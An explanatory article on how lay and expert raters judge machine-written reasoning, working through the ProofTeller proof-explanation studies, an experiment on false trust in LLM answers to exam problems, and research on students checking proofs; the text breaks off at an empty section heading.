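# Judging machine reasoning with lay raters: what small studies can and cannot show

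## What do people judge when they rate machine reasoning?

In human evaluation of machine reasoning, people score the arguments that AI systems write. Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. The text being scored may be a reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. It may also be a mathematical proof or an explanation, which is meant to tell a reader why an answer holds, whether or not it records how the model got there. Researchers treat human scores as the standard for such texts, and also use them to check the automatic judges (other language models) that now do much of the scoring. The human raters are often lay raters, who have no training in the subject of the text they judge. A study's panel, the group of raters whose judgements it combines, tends to be small. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*,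 Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers from the main conferences on language technology that used people to judge longer machine-written texts. Among the papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three.

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It writes that an odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2k + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2, or 2(2k + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

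This proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number is easy to follow, its algebra is right and its conclusion is true. But it writes both numbers as 2k + 1, so it covers only equal numbers, such as 3 + 3 or 7 + 7, and not 3 + 5. A sound proof needs a different letter for each number, as in (2j + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2(j + k + 1). Logicians call the faulty version invalid because proving the claim for equal numbers does not prove it for unequal ones. The meaning of a score for this proof would depend on which question the raters had in mind.

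### The usual design

In a typical study, researchers first take a sample of a model's outputs. In the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, the number of rated items ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. The researchers then remove anything that shows which system wrote each output, so that raters' opinions of a company or model don't affect the scores. Raters receive a rubric, which is a written description of what each score means, and record their judgements in a fixed format. Yes-or-no verdicts were the most common format in the review (26% of papers), followed by choices between two outputs and Likert scales, on which raters pick a numbered degree of quality or agreement (22% each). Finally, the researchers combine several raters' judgements into one, by averaging or majority vote, and report how far the raters agreed, often as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected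 by chance.

Only about half of the reviewed papers included the guidelines their raters used, and about half of those with more than one rater reported how closely the raters agreed.

Two recent studies gave their panels very different jobs. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models really do better or worse when a question is reworded, or whether crude automatic marking only makes it look that way. To check an automatic judge, they recruited three undergraduates who knew nothing about the study. Each student read the question, the correct answer and the model's answer in a spreadsheet, then entered 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong or ambiguous. A majority vote settled disagreements. Each student marked 3,600 answers in about six hours, or one every six seconds, for a $75 gift card. The students agreed closely even on graduate-level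 science questions, because they had the answer key and did not need to know any science. They agreed less on questions about stories, probably because a model's answer can mean the same as the key but be worded differently.

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models told to answer directly still reason in their visible text. Five annotators read 402 passages that models had written before their final answers. They saw the question and the passage, but not the model's name, its instructions, its final answer or whether that answer was right. They scored each passage's relevance to the question from 1 to 5, chose one of five labels, such as "paraphrase-only" or "explicit reasoning", and copied out the words that supported their choice. A passage qualified as "explicit reasoning" if it contained at least one inferential step, even a shallow or wrong one.

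The odd-numbers proof would score well in both studies. If the question was whether the sum is always even, an undergraduate with the answer key would enter 1. An annotator using the rubric of Lei and colleagues would label the text explicit reasoning and probably give it a 5 for relevance, since it connects several steps that bear on the question. Neither rater would be making a mistake, but neither panel was asked to judge whether an argument holds up, so the raters' high agreement in both studies is not evidence that the models reasoned soundly.

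### Five qualities behind one score

Raters who give a high score may be judging the reasoning's clarity, correctness, faithfulness to a source, faithfulness to the model's own process, or usefulness. Each judgment requires different knowledge.

Clarity is how easily a reader can follow a text, whether or not it is right. The odd-numbers proof would score near the top because it is short and tidy. A rater who can read the language and symbols in a text is the best authority on whether it was easy for them to follow. In *ReFIne* (2025), crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, compared traces from a model that sets out its facts and plan before reasoning with traces from a plain version of the same model. They found the planned traces easier to follow in 52.4% of comparisons and the plain ones in 46.7%. The margin is narrow, and these ratings don't show which traces were correct.

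Reasoning is correct if its conclusion is true and each step follows from what precedes it. Raters can often judge the conclusion without checking the steps. For example, a proof that any two odd numbers add up to an even number might wrongly assume at the start that the two numbers are equal. A rater who adds up a few pairs of odd numbers will be satisfied that the conclusion is true, but the proof is still faulty. Right answers with faulty steps are common in machine output. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites an earlier test in which their share reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. To judge the steps, a rater must know the rules of the subject well enough to apply them line by line. Where a machine can check the steps, by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring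 AI Reasoning*, prefer that to scores under a rubric, which they regard as weaker evidence.

Lay raters can notice gaps in a trace, which can look like errors in the steps. If a trace continues "Next, we add 42 to 16" and no earlier line mentions 42, a rater can spot the gap without using any mathematics. The odd-numbers proof has no such gaps. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish gaps from false steps, since the missing line may be true, and they add that people differ over which lines a text needs. The annotators of one data set marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, while those of another marked it as unnecessary.

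Source faithfulness is whether a text says only what a given proof or document supports. Raters need the source and the ability to read it, but they don't need to know whether it is true. If a second model explains the faulty proof in everyday words, "take an odd number and add it to itself" is a faithful explanation because it keeps the flaw. Adding a second letter without saying so would improve the mathematics but make the explanation less faithful. Rating faithfulness properly is slow. For *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), eleven raters read traces beside the evidence, split the reasoning into single claims, flagged the unsupported ones and gave a faithfulness score from 1 to 5. The source can also be an image. In *SpatialChain* (2026), two annotators checked a model's answers and reasoning against an image, and they agreed less about whether the reasoning was faithful than about whether the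 answer was correct.

Process faithfulness is whether a text reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A model might write the odd-numbers proof because it worked through the algebra. Or it might have seen many times in its training text that odd plus odd makes even, settled on the answer at once, and written the algebra afterwards without having used it. The text could be identical in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understand how the model works don't need the explanation, and people who don't understand can only say how convincing it sounds. A rater would need evidence from experiments on the model. Nwadike and colleagues describe one such experiment, which involves changing a step that should matter and seeing whether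 the answer changes. Tests of this kind rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers nevertheless ask readers to judge it. The instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tell human labellers to read a question, a trace and an answer, and to decide whether the trace reflects the model's internal reasoning.

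The word "faithfulness" on a rating form does not reliably show what the raters judged. Lee and Hockenmaier found it used for agreement with the question and earlier steps as well as for agreement with the model's inner process, and rating forms use it in still other ways. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the item with that label was about whether the reasoning had major gaps or missing steps. In *ReFIne*, "commitment faithfulness" meant that a trace followed its stated plan, which anyone can check by reading. The chemists who rated traces for *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) used a single criterion that required the model both to reach its answer from the trace alone and to make no sudden leaps. A doctorate in chemistry helps a rater spot sudden leaps, but not determine what the model relied on.

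How useful a text is depends on the reader and their purpose. A pupil who only wants a reminder that odd plus odd makes even loses nothing by reading the faulty proof, but a student who is learning to write proofs may copy the mistake. Raters can report whether a text helped them if they share the researchers' purpose. Their performance on a task is better evidence than their opinion, but even good performance shows only that the text was useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important words in a model's input, but actually picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions without learning anything true about how the model produces its answers.

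### What a lay rater may not know

Lay raters by definition lack training in the subject. They often also have trouble reading its notation and evaluating arguments, and these two problems lead to different mistakes.

A rater who knows the subject can tell whether statements are true, for instance whether a chemical reaction would run as described. Nearly every adult knows enough about the subject to judge the statements in the odd-numbers proof. A rater who knows the formal notation can read 2k + 1 as "some odd number" and knows that a letter keeps one value throughout an argument. To a rater who doesn't know that convention, the repeated 2k + 1 looks like a harmless way of writing "an odd number and another odd number". Knowing how to evaluate an argument is separate from both. It includes seeing that a claim about any two odd numbers needs a proof that covers every pair, and that a proof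 covering only some pairs fails even if its conclusion is true.

These gaps do not always occur together. An engineer who reads the notation fluently may confirm that the algebra is right and still miss the fault. A lawyer who knows no algebra may hear that the argument adds an odd number to itself and immediately ask about two different odd numbers, such as 3 and 5. A course in mathematics does not guarantee skill at judging arguments either. Even simple proofs rely on a good deal of unstated logic, and in *The Use of Logic in Teaching Proof*, Epp cites evidence that a significant number of college mathematics students arrive without an intuitive feeling for it.

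Calling a panel "non-expert" tells readers little about what its raters know. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, recommends in a checklist that researchers discuss the knowledge a rating task requires and compare it with the qualifications they selected for. Readers often cannot make that comparison themselves. In the review by Mei and colleagues, 29% of the papers gave no demographic information about the raters.

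### Why researchers ask lay raters anyway

Money is one reason. The chemistry study paid its five specialists $10 for each trace they rated, and each rated 15. The undergraduates Hua and colleagues recruited earned about two cents per answer. At the specialists' rate, the 10,800 judgements in the Hua study would have cost $108,000, though the two jobs are hardly comparable, since following a chemical argument takes far longer than matching an answer to a key.

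Lay raters are also quicker to find. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of research on machine-written poems, stories and other creative text, found that most papers used non-experts, and that papers needing experts had few raters because experts are hard to recruit. Students are easy for university researchers to reach. Among the papers in the 2026 review that described their raters, 31% recruited students and 13% used their own authors.

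A better reason than either for using lay raters is that they resemble the intended readers. If a hospital wants a model to explain test results to patients, doctors can check whether the explanations are medically accurate, but their training makes it hard for them to judge whether a patient would understand. Raters without that training are better suited to judge this.

### Reliability and validity

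Reliability is how far ratings would repeat: whether the same people would give the same scores next month, and whether other people would give similar ones. Validity, as a property of ratings, is how far they measure the quality that the researchers claim to measure. (It has nothing to do with the logician's sense of a valid argument.)

Ten lay raters might all score the odd-numbers proof 5 out of 5 for correctness because they find it easy to follow and know that its conclusion is true. If they gave the same scores a month later, their ratings would be perfectly reliable but still wrong about correctness, since the proof is flawed. The same scores would be good data on the proof's clarity.

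Poor reliability also damages validity, because scores that change from one occasion to the next cannot be measuring a fixed property of the text. *The Reasoning Trap* identified this problem in human faithfulness ratings, concluding that they were not a stable standard for comparison when raters were prepared in the usual ways.

Researchers sometimes blur reliability and validity. The checklist in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* puts agreement between raters and comparison with trusted ratings under one heading, "result validity", although agreement is evidence of reliability and only the comparison can show that the raters were right. Mei and colleagues do not treat reported agreement as sufficient evidence of a good evaluation. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the panel, for instance from a mathematician who has checked the same proofs and noticed the second k.

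## What did five raters establish about machine explanations of verified proofs?

When a proof is already known to be sound, raters only have to compare the explanation with it, not search the proof for hidden flaws. Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *ProofTeller*, where they had language models explain 150 proofs for non-experts. The proofs came from automated reasoners, which are programs that derive conclusions by fixed logical rules. Five people rated the explanations.

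Fifty of the proofs are about biology, 50 about recipes and 50 about drones. The biology proofs draw on a public ontology of cell lines (an ontology is a formal catalogue of things and how they are related), and the recipe proofs on a food ontology that the researchers built themselves. The drone proofs apply rules about critical situations to sensor readings such as temperature. The proofs range in length from a handful of steps to dozens.

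One short proof concludes that a bread recipe is vegan. It starts from the facts that water and flour are vegan and that every ingredient of the bread is one or the other. It also defines a vegan recipe as a food recipe whose ingredients are all vegan. The conclusion follows in a few steps, but the file writes them in symbols, with lines such as "bread ⊑ vegan recipe".

Each model had to pick up to three steps that contributed most to the conclusion, summarise the proof, and write a message of at most 20 words to a particular reader. For biology, the reader was a tenth-grade student learning about cells; for recipes, a sixth-grade student learning about allergens and diets; and for drones, a pilot monitoring an autonomous drone.

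### The students' versions

For comparison with the models, two graduate students did the same three tasks without AI tools. Both practised on 30 proofs and received comments from an expert. They then split the other 120 between them, so for most proofs the "human" version is one person's work.

The researchers scored each chosen step by how far back in the proof it lay, from 0 for the final conclusion to 1 for the most distant starting facts. The students' choices averaged about 0.4, and above 0.5 for drones. Most of the nine models chose steps closer to the conclusion. For one proof about a damaged rotor, the small model SmolLM3-3B generated a message to the pilot saying that a warning of drone damage had triggered a level 5 warning. The student wrote, "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!"

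This bias towards the conclusion is measured by counting steps, so it depends on the two students' choices of steps rather than on the five raters. The expert's comments had made those choices consistent, so the students' work can't show how much people's choices would normally vary.

### The scores

The five raters scored, from 1 to 5, summaries and messages by the students and by four of the models, which are modest by current standards. Faithfulness meant that the proof supported every statement. Coverage meant that a summary included all the key steps, or that a message gave the conclusion and at least one main reason. Appropriateness meant that a message suited its reader. The last column gives the raters' agreement as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

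| Criterion | Students | GPT-4.1-mini | Mistral-3.2-24B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: faithfulness | 4.80 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.76 | 0.813 |
| Summary: coverage | 4.80 | 4.60 | 4.63 | 3.84 | 3.65 | 0.442 |
| Summary: readability | 4.35 | 3.57 | 3.83 | 3.84 | 4.05 | 0.677 |
| Summary: conciseness | 4.55 | 3.79 | 4.01 | 4.14 | 4.07 | 0.721 |
| Message: faithfulness | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.67 | 0.774 |
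| Message: coverage | 4.47 | 4.33 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 3.69 | 0.656 |
| Message: appropriateness | 4.59 | 3.89 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 3.54 | 0.678 |

The students ranked first on every measure. The raters seem to have judged clarity and faithfulness separately, rather than simply rewarding pleasant prose. Among the models, they rated Llama-3.1-8B's summaries the most readable but the least faithful, and GPT-4.1-mini's the least readable but tied for the most faithful.

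Llama-3.1-8B had ranked near the top on automatic measures of resemblance to the students' texts. The raters added information that these measures had missed, since one wrong word can make a statement false while hardly changing a summary's resemblance to another text.

Jobanputra and colleagues write that GPT-4.1-mini led on all three message criteria, but Llama-3.3-70B scored higher on faithfulness in their figures, 4.44 to 4.24. Llama wrote very short messages, such as "Cell derivation from Mus musculus" (the house mouse). A message like this makes few claims that could be wrong, but it is of little use to a tenth-grader.

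The averages also don't show how serious the errors were, which would matter to a pilot. Under the rubric, a summary with minor paraphrases gets 4 for faithfulness and one that misstates key facts gets 2. Llama-3.1-8B's average of 3.76 could come from many summaries with minor flaws, or from mostly perfect ones and a few that were badly wrong.

### How a verified proof changes the question

The automated reasoner had already made sure that each step of a proof follows. The researchers told raters to assume that the proof was the "gold standard", so raters did not have to judge whether its starting facts were true. When asked whether an explanation was correct, raters were therefore being asked to judge its faithfulness to the proof.

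The change means that raters need much less specialist knowledge. One biology proof concerns RMUG-S, a cell line from a woman's ovarian tumour. According to the proof, RMUG-S is a type of immortal cell line, meaning one whose cells can divide indefinitely, and it comes from part of a human. The ontology defines an "immortal human cell line cell" as anything that meets both conditions, so RMUG-S is one. A rater who has never heard of RMUG-S can still check that a summary contains these facts and adds no others.

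But the proof's conclusion can be false if the ontology behind it is wrong. GPT-4.1-mini wrote, for a sixth-grade reader, that a shepherd's pie needs a special allergen label because it contains carrots. A rater who has never seen such a label would have to set aside any doubt about it when scoring faithfulness. If the ontology were wrong about carrots, a false message could still earn a 5. The students' 4.80 therefore doesn't estimate how often their summaries were true.

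### What the raters still had to understand

Raters need some logic to check a summary against a proof. The proofs use one symbol for "is a type of" and another for "is the same as". Every RMUG-S cell is an immortal human cell line cell, but many immortal human cell line cells are not RMUG-S, so a summary that calls the two "equivalent" gets the proof wrong. Llama-3.1-8B made this mistake repeatedly. A rater who knows the difference would probably give such a summary 2, for misstating a key fact. A rater who takes "equivalent" loosely to mean "is a" might see a minor paraphrase and give it 4.

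The researchers noticed this pattern after asking the raters to explain some of their low scores. That suggests at least one rater knew the difference, although the researchers may have spotted the pattern themselves.

The drone proofs also involve time. In one, the drone's internal temperature was 48 degrees one second ago. A rule states that any reading above 40 creates a risk of internal damage for the next ten seconds, so the drone is at risk now and for nine more seconds. The proof doesn't include the current temperature, so it doesn't support the message "Your drone is overheating", even though the message sounds fair. To object, a rater has to notice that the risk continues after the reading that caused it. The logic behind these proofs also has different operators for "at some time in this period" and "throughout this period", each with a past and a future version.

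Raters can spot other errors without knowing logic. In *Explaining Critical Situations Over Sensor Data Streams Using Proofs and Natural Language*, a 2024 forerunner of the study, Borgwardt, Demberg and colleagues gave a model a proof that a drone was at risk because its temperature had reached 30 degrees. The model's summary added that the heat was "likely because the drone is flying". Anyone who checks the proof can see that it gives no cause for the heat, but the addition is plausible enough that a hurried rater might not check.

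Even trained people sometimes misread logical formulas about time. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate short formulas from a related logic into English. Students on a logic course got 23% wrong in one round and 24% in another, and researchers who had seen the logic before got 15% wrong. A common mistake was to describe the right condition at the wrong time. Earlier students had had trouble with these formulas, so error rates on ordinary formulas may be lower.

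Translating logical symbols into English may not be enough to help people judge them correctly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with this kind of formal logic, whether sets of rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time. Since half the sets were valid, a participant who always answered "valid" could expect to be right about 50% of the time. Participants preferred the rules in English but did not do significantly better with them. Their task was harder than checking a summary, because they had to consider every plan the rules allowed. Still, the logic itself was evidently difficult, not only the notation.

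The guide for the five *ProofTeller* raters explains how a proof file is laid out, but not what the logical symbols mean. The paper has a key beneath its example proofs, but it is unclear whether the raters had it. The faithfulness scores are averaged over all three subjects, so good judgement of recipe proofs could hide poor judgement of drone proofs.

### Who the five raters were

Jobanputra and colleagues describe the raters only as "five human annotators". They don't report the raters' education, occupation, language background or experience with logic, or whether any of them had flown a drone or taught a child. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether they were lay raters.

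The raters' links to the researchers are only slightly clearer. According to the ethics statement, every participant in the evaluation was either a co-author or paid more than the minimum wage, given as €14.50 an hour. The acknowledgements list five people, none of them authors, who helped with the human evaluation. If those five were the raters, none of the raters was an author, though they could still have been the authors' colleagues or students. The paper also does not mention hiding which texts the students had written. A rater who could recognise those texts might have favoured them, which matters because the students' lead is the largest and most consistent difference in the scores.

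The number of texts each rater scored is also missing. Students and models together would have produced 750 summaries and 750 messages for the 150 proofs. At one minute per text, rating them all would take 25 hours, not counting time spent reading the proofs. The raters may have scored all of them or only a sample. Without that number, or any measure of how much the scores varied, readers can't tell whether a gap such as 4.11 versus 4.24 is more than chance. The students' lead of 0.80 on summary faithfulness is much less likely to be due to chance.

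### One expert and 20 drone messages

The researchers suspected that models wrote worse messages when they concentrated on steps near the conclusion. To test this, they had one expert rate the appropriateness of messages from 20 drone cases in which a model had picked such steps. Mistral-3.2-24B averaged 4.10, GPT-4.1-mini 3.40, Llama-3.1-8B 3.10 and Llama-3.3-70B 2.50. All but Mistral's were below the five raters' averages, and the researchers concluded that the bias toward these steps made messages less suitable.

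These numbers don't support that conclusion. The expert may have been stricter than the panel, and the panel's averages covered recipes and biology as well as drones. A fair test would have had the same expert rate drone messages based on better steps.

The study does contain a partial comparison. The scores above come from conversations where the models could see the steps they had picked. When they wrote their messages in separate conversations, without seeing those steps, the scores were 4.20, 3.80, 3.10 and 2.60. Three of the four models scored slightly higher this way, which fits the researchers' suspicion. But only GPT-4.1-mini's score changed by more than 0.1, which is a total of two points over 20 messages.

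The content of the messages is better evidence because anyone can check it by reading them. The models' messages often included details like "Warning level: X" and left out a cause of the danger, whereas the students never mentioned warning levels. Whether this makes a message worse for a pilot is the expert's opinion, and the paper doesn't state the expert's field or whether the expert had also coached the students. If the same person did both, the low scores may partly reflect advice that the students had received and the models had not.

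### Comparing proofs with bare justifications

In July 2026 Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues published a follow-up under the same title to find out whether a model needs the whole proof or only its justification, a smallest set of starting facts and rules from which the conclusion follows. For the vegan bread, a justification would list the facts about ingredients and the definition of a vegan recipe, but not the steps in between. GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B wrote messages from both kinds of input, and seven raters chose between the messages in 120 pairs.

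| Subject | Pairs | Proof-based better | Justification-based better | Tied or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 40 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 40 | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

For drones, the raters preferred the message based on the full proof in 33 pairs and the justification-based message in three. In one pair, the justification-based message was "Warning! Drone near rock at position x9y13 with high speed at current time", while the proof-based message warned that the drone might crash into a rock ahead. The raters were instructed to favor short messages that state the key conclusion clearly and give a reason, and by that standard they chose sensibly.

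The biology result is weaker. Justification-based messages won 18 pairs and lost 7. If neither kind were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

Jobanputra and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that messages based on justifications may be closer to how laypeople see complex biological reasoning. Yet they call the seven raters "human experts" without saying what they were expert in. The acknowledgements name four of the participants. One had written earlier papers on logical proofs with two of the authors, and another had helped with the 2025 evaluation. Some of the panel may therefore have been specialists in logic with no training in biology. Those raters would have been laypeople in biology but still adults who knew how such proofs work, and a tenth-grader may want something different.

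The example offered in support has a simpler explanation, which is that the message the raters preferred is more specific and easier to understand. It gave glioblastoma, a type of cancer, as part of the reason why some cells count as a cancer cell line. The alternative, based on the proof, was "D-392MG cells are cancer models and immortal, making them cancer cell lines." A biologist might well choose the first message too. The researchers suggest that naming the cancer may have made the sentence more credible. They also describe the justification-based messages as "high-level", although in this pair the proof-based message was more general.

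The comparison shows that seven people preferred certain messages. To find out whether they preferred them because they thought like laypeople, the researchers would have to show the same pairs to biologists and to people without biology training, and see whether the two groups chose differently.

### Which conclusions depend on the raters

Even if the five raters of 2025 had no training in logic, biology or flying, their readability scores would still be good evidence that people like them found the students' summaries easier to read than the models', provided the raters did not know who wrote each summary. They could also tell when a summary was padded or when formal notation had been left in a message.

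Lay raters' faithfulness scores would be good evidence about plain additions and contradictions, such as an invented cause for a drone's temperature, but poor evidence about errors involving equivalence and time. Raters who miss such errors would score the models that make them too highly. They might also mark down Mistral-3.2-24B and GPT-4.1-mini, which copied technical terms from the proofs, for accurate wording that the raters could not follow. The students would probably keep their large lead despite both problems, but the order of the models might change, because their summaries differ by at most 0.24 on faithfulness. Settling that order would require raters who can read the logic.

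Judging a summary's coverage also requires such people, because a rater has to decide which steps the conclusion needs before noticing that one is missing. The five raters agreed least on coverage.

Specialists in logic have no advantage in judging whether a message suits its audience. The raters could only guess what would suit a sixth-grader, which sixth-graders themselves should judge. They also had to guess for pilots, who might want to know where the rock is. Borgwardt and colleagues had in mind a pilot taking control of a drone that had been flying itself. The pilot might hear the warning aloud because there was already so much to look at. A rater at a desk, with the proof open beside the message, cannot tell whether that pilot would understand it in time.

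## Can people without the expertise tell sound reasoning from unsound?

The raters in the *ProofTeller* study could compare each explanation with a verified proof. People who rate machine reasoning usually have no such reference and must find any faults by reading the text itself. In experiments with exam answers and short mathematical proofs, people without specialist training did this only slightly better than chance, and sometimes no better. Specialists did much better, but they too missed errors and sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was good enough.

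### Judging answers to a hard exam

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates recruited online to judge AI answers to problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had learned some mathematics, physics and chemistry at school but were unlikely to be able to solve problems this hard. The researchers wanted participants who knew more than a complete layperson, because someone who can't read the notation gets nothing from any explanation.

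Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose the other four at random. One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2 and gave four possible answers. Participants first said whether they knew how to solve the problem, then saw the model's answer and decided whether it was right. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study took about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem.

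The researchers planned five groups of 25 people, which differed in what came with the answer. One group saw the answer alone. Another saw the model's full reasoning trace, and another saw a summary of the trace in fewer than 250 words. For the fourth group, a second model wrote an explanation of why the answer was right, whether or not it was. For the last group, the second model wrote one case for the answer and one against it. The answer to the integral problem was right, so the case against it could only list mistakes that someone might have made. One such mistake was getting −1 instead of 1 for a smaller integral, which would lead to option B.

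| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

These accuracies come from the paper's appendix. The main text has slightly different ones, ranging from 53.8% for the answer alone to 60.4% for the trace and also for the two-sided case, but only the appendix figures are consistent with the other columns.

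People who saw only the answer did about as well as guessing, which would give an accuracy of 50%. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 46.1% to 60.1%. People who saw a trace, or cases for and against, did better than guessing but still got four judgements in ten wrong.

Participants' prior knowledge seems to have mattered more than the explanations they read. Participants who said they immediately knew the solution correctly judged 80.0% of answers shown without an explanation, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve the problem. Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy was highest with full traces, at 58.9%. Some of the difference may be due to problem difficulty, since people probably claimed to know the solutions to easier problems.

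### Did explanations create false trust?

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of answers a person accepted as correct that were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong, a false trust of 47.3%. Someone who accepted every answer in this study would have a false trust of 50%.

False trust was highest among participants given no explanation and lower in all four other groups, yet the researchers write in their introduction that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with giving no explanation. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, but they keep the claim in the introduction.

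The researchers did not test whether the differences in false trust were larger than chance would produce. The biggest difference was 6.4 percentage points, between the answer alone and the two-sided case. If the two formats led to false trust equally often, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in three. The study therefore gives no good evidence that explanations changed false trust in either direction.

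According to the abstract, however, traces and one-sided explanations led people to accept more answers whether or not they were correct. The results for traces don't fit this claim. People who saw a trace accepted 75.0% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw none, and the two groups accepted almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The results for one-sided explanations fit a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%, but acceptance of right answers rose by much more.

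The researchers recommend the two-sided case. With it, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. Summaries also improved both, by smaller margins, although the researchers call the two-sided case the only format that did so. Full traces gave the same overall accuracy as the two-sided case.

The appendix contains one test of whether the two-sided case made people more accurate than the answer alone. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone (p = 0.032). A difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the format had no effect. In the appendix's simpler comparison of raw percentages, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided case, but the interval runs from 2.6 points in favour of the answer alone to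 17.0 points in favour of the two-sided case. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

The first analysis allows for differences between people, which normally makes an estimate less certain. Here it gave the more certain estimate of the two, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers also ran twelve tests of this kind on participants' judgements without correcting for the number of tests. Only one other test gave a p-value below 0.05. In that test, people accepted more wrong answers after reading a one-sided case than after a two-sided one (58.0% against 46.9%), but the simpler comparison is again consistent with no difference. The two-sided format is promising but needs a larger trial.

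Participants' sense of being helped was a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answer. They found the one-sided case helpful 83.0% of the time and the full trace only 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer in 86.7% of cases, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

The researchers made half of the answers wrong so that misplaced trust would show up, but current models are often right far more than half the time. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and raters accept and reject its answers at the same rates as the people who read two-sided cases. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 307 right ones and 27 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten of their rejections would be mistaken. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, would be only about 3.5%, even though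 the raters were no better at spotting errors.

### Errors that students miss in proofs

Research on how students read proofs comes closer to testing whether people can judge an argument than studies that use exam answers, which test whether people can judge a conclusion.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates, all training to be mathematicians or mathematics teachers, who were taking a first course on writing proofs. The students read four short arguments by earlier students for the theorem that if the square of a positive whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one of the arguments was a proof.

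One faulty argument goes from n² = 3x to n × n = 3x, and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n, with no reason given for the last step. The missing reason is that 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. Without it, the same wording would "prove" something false about 4: if n is 2, then n × n = 4 × 1, but 4 does not divide 2.

Another argument proved the converse of the theorem instead of the theorem itself. It assumed early on that n = 3m and calculated that n² = 9m², which shows that multiples of 3 have squares that are multiples of 3. The algebra is right, so a reader who only checks calculations will probably miss the error. To notice it, the reader has to compare what the argument assumes and concludes with what the theorem says.

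Of the students' first verdicts on this argument, two were right, four were wrong and two were "unsure". One student "liked it" and could "see it better than the rest". Across all four arguments, 15 of the 32 first verdicts were right, eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". Selden and Selden suggest that the students would have done about as well by chance. That is slightly harsh, since it counts "unsure" as a failure. When students gave a definite verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23, although coin tosses would often produce a similar result.

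By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right (81%). The students had reread the arguments and discussed them with the interviewer, who taught their course. The interviewer answered general questions about proofs but never revealed which arguments were sound. In the final round, the students could also no longer answer "unsure". The study can't separate the effects of these conditions. It does show that many students knew enough to find faults they had missed at first, though with prompting that a rater who reads a text once, alone, doesn't get.

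Most of the errors students noticed were small and local. Five students objected to equations such as n² = 9n² in the worst of the arguments, and four noticed that 3n + 1 is not a general way to write an odd number. Most spent considerable time on a line whose errors didn't affect whether the argument worked. One student studied that argument for 15 minutes and decided it was a proof apart from a minor slip in notation. Only two students said that the argument assuming n = 3m had proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves beforehand.

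The students said they read proofs slowly and made sure that each step followed, but their verdicts were less accurate than this suggests. Several also said they would test a proof with an example, but few did so during the interviews. A rater's claim to have checked every step is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### Where experts look

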